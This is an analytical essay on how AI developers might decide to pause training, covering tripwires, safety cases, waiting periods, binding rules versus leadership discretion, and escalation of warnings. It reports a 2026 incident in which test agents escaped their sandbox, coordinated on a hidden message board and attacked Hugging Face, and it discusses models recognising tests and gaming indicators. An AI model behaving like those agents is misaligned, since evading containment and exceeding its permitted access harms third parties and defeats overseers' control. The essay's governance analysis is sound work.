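Of these triggers, if-then commitments have been in use the longest. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes them as commitments that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay release or development if it needs to. He calls X a tripwire, and his example is the ability to walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published policies along these lines by December 2024, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that they set conditions for halting development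 and deployment if the company's safeguards fell short.

Most tests are much easier than the task a developer fears, so they can provide reassurance about a weak model but little evidence about a strong one. Karnofsky therefore wants each tripwire to have a "limit eval", the hardest test anyone could run in principle, such as having the model guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. Such tests would be slow and expensive, but in a critical period they could serve as a backstop if capabilities jump past all the cheaper tests. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (2024), Karnofsky doesn't claim that the early commitments were rigorous, and compares them to the first version of a product, which a company releases and then keeps fixing. That is reasonable for a young field, but a trigger that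 the company may revise at any time does little to constrain it when the trigger is about to fire.

If-then commitments also fit alignment badly, because a company can test for a dangerous skill but has no comparable test for good aims.

Alaga and Schuett extend the idea to several companies, so that when one developer's model fails a test, the others are told and pause work on similar models. They describe four versions, in which companies pause voluntarily under public pressure, companies agree with each other to pause, one auditor tests the models of every participating company, or the law requires both the tests and the pause. Companies could adopt the voluntary version immediately, but they could abandon it just as quickly. An agreement between competitors to pause might break antitrust law, which is a good argument for the auditor, since the companies would then deal with an outside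 body rather than each other.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (the stage that rewards a model for finishing tasks). OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a full safety case. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn describes the review process in 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new discovery, such as a security hole, undermines the case, the company pauses all the affected runs at once.

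In the fictional *AI 2027*, four votes out of ten weren't enough to stop Agent-4, but a single veto would have been. OpenAI's reviewers, however, all work for OpenAI. The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and they also leave out internal deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, so a good case for training a model in a sealed environment doesn't justify deploying it on the company's code. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release.

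On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a broader limit in the company essay *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for evolving limits on how much smarter AI may become than people, because they argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Developers would pass each capability threshold only after demonstrating adequate safeguards, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor the models.

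The main indicator they favour is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Pachocki (2026) had argued for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which included OpenAI's own figures. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that the logarithm of the score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 as skills in mathematics and hacking emerged. Perplexity is appealing because it tends to change before surprising abilities appear, and because nobody has to guess which abilities to test.

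Perplexity has a poor record as an alarm, though. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Most of the progress in those years came from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering, and reasoning doesn't lower perplexity. A trigger based on perplexity alone would not have fired. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that Pachocki concedes this weakness, as well as the difficulty of comparing companies that use different data. He and Altman both want other measurements alongside it. The rest of the trigger has a larger gap. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as finding no definition of the milestone that would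 let developers continue, and nothing on who would check it.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a waiting period that does not depend on measuring danger. For a fixed time after training, a new model could not be used to make later models more capable. He suggested 60 to 90 days at first, with a government agency able to lengthen it. This speed limit on recursive self-improvement is one of his five principles for American legislation. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which applies to each model that advances the frontier, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Researchers may use the model for safety and security work immediately, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

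The length of the wait limits what can be done during it. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit in a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, so even 14 days would give that sort of test much more time. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects only a modest delay from either period, but he thinks 14 days is worth having, partly as practice (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). He and his colleagues had earlier suggested about nine months.

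Caps on research computing are equally mechanical. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the government could make companies spend, for example, at least 70 per cent of their computing on serving customers and at least 25 per cent on safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Auditors can measure computing use far more easily than they can judge a model's aims. Amodei prefers to have regulators block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards. This targets the danger directly, but the danger is hard to measure.

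The pause for a convention would happen only once. The United States would commit in advance to stop frontier development for a month when AI began to improve explosively, and would use the month to draft treaties with any countries that also stopped. Benchmarks would guide the decision to pause, but a panel of experts would make it, in case the benchmarks turn out to measure the wrong thing. A country with a lead of more than a month could pause that long and stay ahead, but the delegates might not agree on much in that time unless most of the drafting happens beforehand.

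### The dispute over safety cases

Westover of the AI Futures Project argues against relying on safety cases as the main way to slow or stop AI development. He doubts that anyone can write a convincing one and fears that auditors would approve weak ones. He also compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge, which is unwise even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, because the brakes may be worse than expected. He adds that a company that gets close to building a dangerous model has produced a recipe that someone could steal, even if the company never uses the model. Finally, he argues that rivals will more readily believe a company that slows down now than one that promises to stop later.

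He adds that if a bad result blocks a model, companies have a reason not to run the tests that could produce one, and the public would then know less about what the models can do. He also worries that the system could cause too long a pause and let an adversary get ahead.

The best reply starts from work by his own colleagues, Lifland and others, who in August described a risk limit enforced by outside assessors as their "best guess as to the ideal regulatory regime", though a hard one to run well. Such a limit rewards a company for choosing a safer but less efficient way to build AI, and lets it go faster when it has good evidence of safety. A waiting period or a computing cap treats a safe model and a dangerous one alike. A waiting period also ends on schedule, even if the evidence has got worse.

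Alignment tests also led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra despite commercial pressure. But Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Altman treated the cancellation as normal business. Nobody has yet shown that a failed safety case would halt a training run that a company badly wanted.

A waiting period and a safety case work better together than either does alone. By the arithmetic above, a developer that takes the risk seriously should start from a standing hold, and a waiting period provides one without anyone having to argue for it. The developer can then use a safety case to decide whether the hold ends on the scheduled date or continues. Westover still objects that the auditors will sign anyway. That is a serious worry, but the waiting period will at least have given outsiders weeks to find problems with the model.

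### Gaming the indicator

If a company must stop its most valuable project when a number crosses a threshold, people will look for ways to change the number, a problem economists know as Goodhart's law. A team under pressure can sincerely believe that a particular test was unfair, so this can happen without any dishonesty.

Each indicator has a weakness. Perplexity depends on which texts the developer picks for the measurement, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits to having used only a small amount of held-out data (text kept out of training). Amodei's waiting period covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid it by improving its models in many small steps, none of them significant. Lifland's estimates of the delay generously assume that the rule would catch every step. A company under a computing cap can get more out of each chip, and a METR employee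 whom Mowshowitz quotes, speaking personally, thinks such efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration. The company could also label capability research as safety research. To deter this, Lifland and colleagues suggest making companies publish all the code and results from their safety computing, which would reveal any disguised capability work to their competitors.

An indicator can also become unreliable because training changes the model's behavior. OpenAI's September guidelines call for developers to track how often models recognize that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block a run. If trainers then penalized models for mentioning tests, the models would mention them less but might still recognize them as often. The guidelines partly address this by keeping the model's written reasoning hidden from the grading software, so that training doesn't teach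 the model to make its reasoning look more innocent.

Using several indicators makes gaming harder, because someone would have to fool all of them. Lifland and colleagues suggest keeping some benchmarks private. More indicators also produce more false alarms. Five independent indicators that each go off wrongly 5 per cent of the time will produce at least one false alarm 23 per cent of the time. If failing to pause when needed is 50 times as harmful as a needless pause, that rate is acceptable, so long as the first pause is short.

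The simplest way to game a pause trigger is to change it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025 that Anthropic had released a model before defining its next safety level, breaking a 2023 promise. NASA loosened its limits on O-ring damage in smaller steps, a few flights at a time. A developer can guard against such gradual loosening by comparing every new model with the same fixed reference. For monitoring, OpenAI could use GPT-5.6 Sol as that reference, since it was the last flagship model before the reasoning became harder to read.

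## Binding rules or leadership discretion

A pause trigger offers little protection if a developer's leaders can ignore it or rewrite it shortly before it would fire. The developer can try to prevent this by binding its leaders, so that work must stop when the trigger fires even if the chief executive disagrees. Or it can leave the decision to the leaders, who will have information that wasn't available when the company wrote the rule. Economists, lawyers and psychologists debated the choice between rules and discretion long before AI developers faced it.

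### Why a sincere promise can fail

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the classic case for binding rules in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They showed that the best plan made in advance may no longer be the best action when the time comes, even if nothing unexpected has happened and the planner's aims haven't changed. Economists call this time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government tries to keep people from building on a flood plain by announcing that it won't pay for flood defences there. Once the houses exist, protecting them is sensible. Builders expect this, so they ignore the announcement.

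A developer that promises to pause is in a similar position, because it gets most of the benefits before the trigger fires and it has to bear the burden of pausing. Researchers who worry about safety take its job offers, rivals feel more able to make the same promise, and officials may hold off on stricter laws. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's staff joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why.

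As an invented example, suppose a company promises to pause if a trigger fires, which has a one in four chance of happening. The promise is worth 3 units to the company if people believe it. Pausing would cost the company 5 units and prevent harm that it values at 3, a net loss of 2, so a leader who is free to choose will carry on. If everyone foresees this, nobody believes the promise and it is worth nothing. A company that can't back out gets the 3 units and a one in four chance of losing 2, for an average gain of 2.5. It therefore gains by giving up the choice, even though it will regret this if the trigger fires. The argument doesn't apply if pausing is in the company's interest anyway.

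The promise is also likely to become harder to keep. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, points out that if OpenAI paused for a month today, its rivals would gain about a month. If a rival's AI could do all of its research, the rival might gain several months' worth of progress in that time. The temptation to break the promise would therefore be strongest in the critical period, when the promise matters most. Investors add to the temptation. Anthropic was private when it first promised to pause, in 2023, but it went public on 19 November 2026 and, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, was soon worth about $1.3 trillion.

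### What a rule written early can get wrong

*Rules versus Standards* (1992), by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, explains the trade-off. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, lawmakers decide in advance what is allowed. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court decides afterwards. Rules take more work to write because lawmakers have to determine the right speed in advance, while standards take more work to apply because someone has to determine it in every case. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often in much the same form, and standards suit rare and varied ones. A critical period would be rare and unfamiliar, so Kaplow's analysis favours a standard such as "stop if the risk is unacceptable".

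Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework, supports him. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) lists cases where it broke the letter of its 2023 rules in their first year. For example, it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy required. Anthropic concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. It also concluded that the deadline had led teams to test often rather than well, and that one early threshold, for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, was too low to justify the safeguards attached to it.

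A later example is harder to judge. In February 2026 Anthropic defined "dramatic acceleration" as AI compressing two years of progress into one. In April it clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, because readers could have taken it to mean researchers' productivity. In July it excluded cases where AI keeps progress steady while other sources of progress slow down. Anthropic concedes in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". All these changes have sensible reasons, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a change fixes a real problem or just suits the company, especially as METR found that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before.

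In Kaplow's analysis, a court applies the standard. At an AI developer, the people who apply it are usually the ones it should restrain, and they benefit from interpreting it leniently. His argument is therefore a good reason to give somebody discretion, but a much weaker reason to give it to the chief executive.

### Formulas against judgement

Psychologists have tested written formulas against expert judgement many times. Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty comparisons, on questions such as how well students would do or whether prisoners would reoffend. The formula did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent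 of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and experts were clearly better in 6 to 16 per cent. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas.

Most of these formulas were based on many past cases with known outcomes, and no developer has such a record for misaligned models. This is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that crude formulas, which add up the relevant signs with equal weights, also tend to beat experts. But someone still has to know which signs matter and whether each one indicates safety or danger. For example, a new model that triggers fewer warnings than the last one may be safer, or it may be better at hiding its misalignment.

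A formula also can't use a fact that its author never thought of. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should overrule the formula. But experts find too many such exceptions. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in 1989 that experts who could see a formula's answer and overrule it usually did worse than the formula alone.

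This evidence supports using formulas for questions a developer faces every week, such as whether an alert is serious enough to stop a run. It gives much less support for using them to judge whether an unprecedented model is safe to use. Even then, leaders who overrule a trigger will probably be wrong more often than they think.

### A rule that pilots mostly ignore

A written rule may also have little effect. Airlines tell crews to abandon a landing, climb away and try again, a manoeuvre called a go-around, if the approach is unstable. An approach is unstable if the plane isn't at the right speed, on the right path and set up to land by a set height, typically 1,000 feet in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather. A 2017 study published by the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, estimated that crews go around in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches.

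Nearly all of those landings end safely, so crews come to think the limits are too strict, much as flights with damaged O-rings reassured NASA. Going around can also be dangerous. The Foundation cites data in which about one in ten reported go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome. Its researchers also found that many pilots thought the limits unrealistic and that managers did little about crews who ignored them.

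Pilots land hundreds of times a year and have seconds to decide whether to abandon a landing, while the leaders of an AI developer would have days to decide whether to stop and might face the decision once. But the leaders would have more to lose by stopping, so there is little reason to expect them to follow a rule more often than pilots do. The more useful lesson from aviation is that a rule becomes optional if nobody questions a crew that ignores it and lands safely. A developer should therefore investigate every ignored trigger as an incident, even when nothing went wrong.

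### What developers now promise

The three leading developers' policies on when they would stop all leave the company a way out that depends on its rivals.

| Developer and version | What should stop work | Who decides | When the promise gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A highly capable model without a strong safety argument, if Anthropic is clearly ahead. If all its rivals have strong safeguards, a model less well protected than theirs | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The board and a trust must also approve if the case rests largely on rivals' risks | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, or rivals' safeguards are weak or unknown |
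| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model with "Critical" capability, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Company leaders, on the advice of a safety group and with a board committee overseeing them | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A model near a critical capability level without adequate safeguards, which the company may put on hold | Internal safety councils | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols |

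Anthropic has moved furthest away from binding rules. Its original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge.

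Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The board member was comparing what Anthropic was giving up to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens when he heard them, which is the standard image for time inconsistency.

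The new policy is weaker in some respects but not all. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* stresses that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards, though it turned some future ones, such as protection against theft by very capable attackers, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised a public risk report every three to six months, and in April it added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. But its remaining commitments to delay work cover only the two situations in the table, and not the most likely one, in which rivals are close behind and nobody knows how good their safeguards are.

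Critics replied that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider safety commitments from any AI company worthless, and asks why another company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep. The timing also looks bad, because Anthropic published the policy without the pledge two weeks after reporting, on 10 February 2026, that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed an early threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case about misalignment, not a pause, so the dates don't show why Anthropic dropped the pledge. But it did revise its promise as the time to keep it came closer, roughly as one would expect from Kydland and Prescott's argument.

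In Anthropic's favour, a promise that nobody believes is worth nothing, and withdrawing one in public is more honest than breaking it in a crisis. Its leaders have also used their discretion to slow down. In November they delayed early training of the next model by six weeks, and Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but adds that at other times it doesn't. Outsiders can't predict which it will do, and the main benefit of a binding rule would be to make that predictable.

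OpenAI's rule is stricter on paper. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" once a model has "Critical" abilities in biology, hacking or self-improvement, until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the conditions: OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition, because outsiders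 can check whether it happened.

The halt rule came close to a real test in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that Astra might be Critical in hacking, and the company put its biggest training run on hold for a few weeks. The Hugging Face attack had just happened, so it is hard to know how much the rule contributed to this decision. OpenAI then released Astra with a Critical rating. The rule allowed this because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that it considers good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out this gap in 2025, arguing that the sections on safeguards don't state how sure the company has to be, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

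Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was already rewriting the framework. The April 2025 version still seems to be the latest public one. Rewriting a rule during the weeks when it might apply is risky even with good intentions, because its drafters know which wording would stop their current project.

OpenAI's rules for self-improvement matter most in a critical period, but their stricter requirements start late. The "High" level, which GPT-6.2 Astra reached, requires only stronger security. One test for the "Critical" level is that the company makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, and can sustain that pace for several months. If meeting the test took three months at that pace, OpenAI would go through about three generations of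 models first. A second test, the arrival of a superhuman research agent, could apply sooner, but it is easier to dispute whether it has been met.

Google DeepMind promises the least. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it said that it might pause release or development if it couldn't find adequate safeguards, and that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It argues that some protections, such as securing a dangerous model against theft, do little good if a rival leaves an equally dangerous model unprotected. That is true of theft but much less true of misalignment, because a developer that trains a misaligned model creates a danger whatever its rivals do.

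If each company will hold back only when the others do, one company's doubt about a rival is enough to make them all stop holding back. OpenAI's leaders propose common standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how its limits would be enforced and what role governments might have.

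### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. They must publish any material change, and their reasons for it, within 30 days, and they may not make materially false statements about how they are implementing the framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

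The Act makes a company's own promises legally binding, so legislators don't have to decide how much risk is too much. But the company still writes those promises, and vague ones are hard to violate. It can also legally loosen its framework if it explains the change within a month. The fine is tiny compared with the cost of a long pause, so damage to the company's reputation is probably the stronger deterrent.

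Developers have also separated their legal compliance documents from their voluntary policies. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice. It described its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also covers legal requirements in separate documents. A promise to halt that appears only in a voluntary policy may be hard to enforce under the Act.

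Developers that sign the stricter European code agree to define in advance how much systemic risk they will accept, and not to proceed if the risk is higher. Signing is voluntary, though, and each developer sets its own limit. Amodei wants American regulators to be able to block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. This would remove the worry about American rivals, and a chief executive couldn't waive the regulators' decision. Time inconsistency would remain, because governments can break promises too, as one does in Kydland and Prescott's flood example. Officials who fear losing to China may also find reasons to let a dangerous project continue.

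### Designs between a rule and a free choice

A developer can combine binding rules with leadership discretion. The simplest way is a default pause with a recorded override. The trigger stops work automatically, and the chief executive can restart it only by signing a written reason that goes to the board the same day. This lets the chief executive act on facts the rule didn't anticipate. A good test of the reason is whether the people who wrote the trigger would have written it differently if they had known the new fact. An alert caused by a faulty sensor would pass this test, but a rival being two months behind would not, because they expected rivals when they wrote the trigger. Overrides can still become routine, as when NASA manager Lawrence Mulloy waived the space shuttle's launch constraint six times in a row, so a second override of the same trigger should need the board's approval.

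Another design requires more votes to continue. In a hypothetical committee of ten, each member independently votes to continue with probability 0.8 if the model is safe and 0.5 if it is dangerous.

| Votes needed to continue | Chance a dangerous model continues | Chance a safe model stops |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 38% | 3% |
| 8 of 10 | 5% | 32% |

Requiring a supermajority to continue prevents most misses but causes many more false alarms. If the committee starts from a 20 per cent risk, requiring eight votes is better whenever a miss is more than about 3.6 times as bad as a needless pause. An eight-vote rule would also have stopped Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, where a 6–4 vote kept it in use. Real members hear the same briefing and often owe their jobs to the same person, so they tend to make the same errors and the benefit would be smaller. Holdouts may also give in to end the meeting. Members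 should write down their votes before the discussion and again at the end.

An outside co-signature means someone whose income doesn't depend on the project must agree before work resumes. Anthropic has a limited version of this rule. When its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals are just as risky, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, must approve the risk report. The rule targets the right argument, because almost any company can make it at almost any time. But the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy write the case, so they can strongly influence whether it appears to depend on that argument. The outside reviewers can publish criticism, usually within 30 days, but they have no veto.

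An expiry date on permission to continue can help. If permission expires after, say, 30 days, the people who want to continue have to make their case again with newer evidence. An expiry date on a pause can do harm, because the company only has to wait. Rules can also have review dates, which addresses Kaplow's worry that old rules fit new situations badly.

The most useful date to set would be a later start for any change that loosens the rules. Anthropic's board can approve a change and publish it on the day it takes effect. If weaker rules took effect only after 90 days, and stricter ones immediately, leaders could still correct mistakes but couldn't weaken a trigger in time to avoid it during a crisis. Ninety days is longer than the whole crisis in *AI 2027*. The same board could vote to abolish the delay, however, unless it were written into something the board can't change alone, such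 as a contract with an outside body or a law like SB 53.

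## Escalating a warning and convening the people who decide

A warning has to reach someone with the power to act before a developer can stop anything, whether under a binding rule or at the chief executive's discretion. Escalation is the route the warning takes from whoever first notices a problem, through the staff who check it, to the people who decide. OpenAI's route failed in July 2026. Its agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not recognize them as its own until four days after Hugging Face had told the public about the attack.

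### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of their safeguards for the test and was running the models in an environment that should have cut them off from the internet. In its technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, OpenAI identified two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it didn't plan to release. The prototype did most of the damage. Nearly all the dates below come from OpenAI. The date Hugging Face shut the agents out comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

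| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission and left each other notes on an internal software service | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed both |
| Saturday 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's internal network | After an alert, responders traced the activity to the hacking test. On-call staff advised that the test needn't stop |
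| 4–5 July | Overloaded the software service, which they already controlled | Responders found the intrusion, took the service offline and repaired it. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI didn't notice |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
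| Sunday 19 July | Broke into parts of OpenAI's cloud systems | An alert arrived at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI made the connection and told Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies two warnings that OpenAI missed or didn't act on, one in late May and one on 27 June. The intrusion that responders found on 5 July was a third warning, and the hardest to overlook. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts the ten days from the attack, which came two weeks after the 27 June warning.

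The test's purpose probably made the problem harder to notice. OpenAI had asked the models to hack, so an alert about hacking could look like a sign that the test was working.

Information also failed to reach the right leaders inside the company. By 27 June responders knew that the agents had turned the software service into a message board, but OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the board or why it mattered. Staff fixed the service, reported the flaw to its manufacturer and let the tests restart. That was a reasonable response to a software flaw, but the agents were still looking for a way out and found one the next day. OpenAI now accepts that new kinds of agent behaviour don't always fit its existing categories of safety and security incident.

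The agents shared what they learned much faster than OpenAI's teams did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, found that more than 50 agents joined the new board and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first message. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

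OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face almost by luck. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials during its investigation and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked them because its attacker had used them. OpenAI could have looked sooner, since Hugging Face had said on 16 July that the attackers were autonomous AI agents. After such a report, every frontier developer should check its own agents the same day.

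OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack. That may be true, but the company made this judgement after it knew what to look for. No outsider has checked why the warnings stalled. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, but the company's own investigation was outside the agreed scope.

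### What a delay costs

Anthropic's September 2026 figure was about 30,000 agents running at once. If a warning about the model behind those agents waits three days for a decision, they do 90,000 agent-days of work in the meantime, or about 246 agent-years. In half an hour, they do about 1.7 agent-years. On 19 July OpenAI took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the test, which would be about 19 agent-years at Anthropic's scale.

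An agent-year isn't worth a year of a researcher's time, because agents repeat each other's work and still need people to direct much of it. Stopping all the agents for three days would also lose the same 90,000 agent-days, so the figure alone doesn't show that a developer should stop. But if the agents keep running and the model turns out to be misaligned, staff also have to review what it did while they waited. Checking one agent-day in a hundred, at an hour each, would take 900 hours, or more than five months of one person's working time. Meanwhile, other work would come to depend on whatever they hadn't checked.

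### Columbia, 2003

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but couldn't tell how badly the wing was damaged, so they wanted the American military to photograph the shuttle in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, counted three requests for images, but NASA never obtained any images.

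One request for the pictures did reach the Defense Department, on 22 January. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked colleagues whether anyone had a formal requirement for them. She found none and cancelled the request the same day, without consulting the engineers who wanted the pictures. A NASA official then told the military that future requests should come through official channels. Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the engineers studying the strike, drafted an email that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He never sent it, and told the investigators he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command.

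NASA's rules called for the mission managers to meet every day. They met five times in 16 days, and not at all over the long weekend after launch. Columbia broke up on 1 February as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing all seven people on board.

Columbia's engineers had to show that the wing was in danger before they could get the pictures they needed to show it. The worried engineers also had to supply the proof on the evening before Challenger's launch, but they were asking to delay the launch, while Columbia's engineers were asking only for information. A developer should approve a request for evidence much more readily than a request to stop work, and it could let its safety staff order a test or pull a log without anyone's permission.

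The lost days may have mattered. At the investigators' request, NASA studied whether it could have launched another shuttle, Atlantis, in time to rescue the crew. It concluded that a rescue would have been very difficult but feasible if managers had learned of the damage within about a week of Columbia's launch and nothing had gone wrong in the rushed preparations.

### OpenAI's board, November 2023

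On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, the chairman, lost his seat on the board and resigned from the company. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the dismissal only moments before the public did. The directors appointed an interim chief executive and replaced her within three days. By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, also signed it. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and only one of the four kept a seat on the board.

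At NASA the warning never properly reached the people who could act on it. OpenAI's directors had the formal power to remove Sam Altman and used it, but they couldn't make the decision last. They gave the staff almost no reasons and had no settled successor. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to remove him, later said they had kept the plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop it. Secrecy may have been the only way to hold the vote, but it also meant that the people whose support the directors needed hadn't heard the case for removing him.

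The dismissal is only indirect evidence about how a decision to stop a dangerous model would go. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarized in March 2024, found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety. Employees might accept a clearly explained pause more easily than the unexplained loss of a popular chief executive. But many of them also stood to profit from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion, and a long pause would threaten similar profits.

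A board should find a willing interim chief executive in advance, hire its own lawyers, and draft an explanation that it can send to staff within the hour. It should also know which senior researchers would stay.

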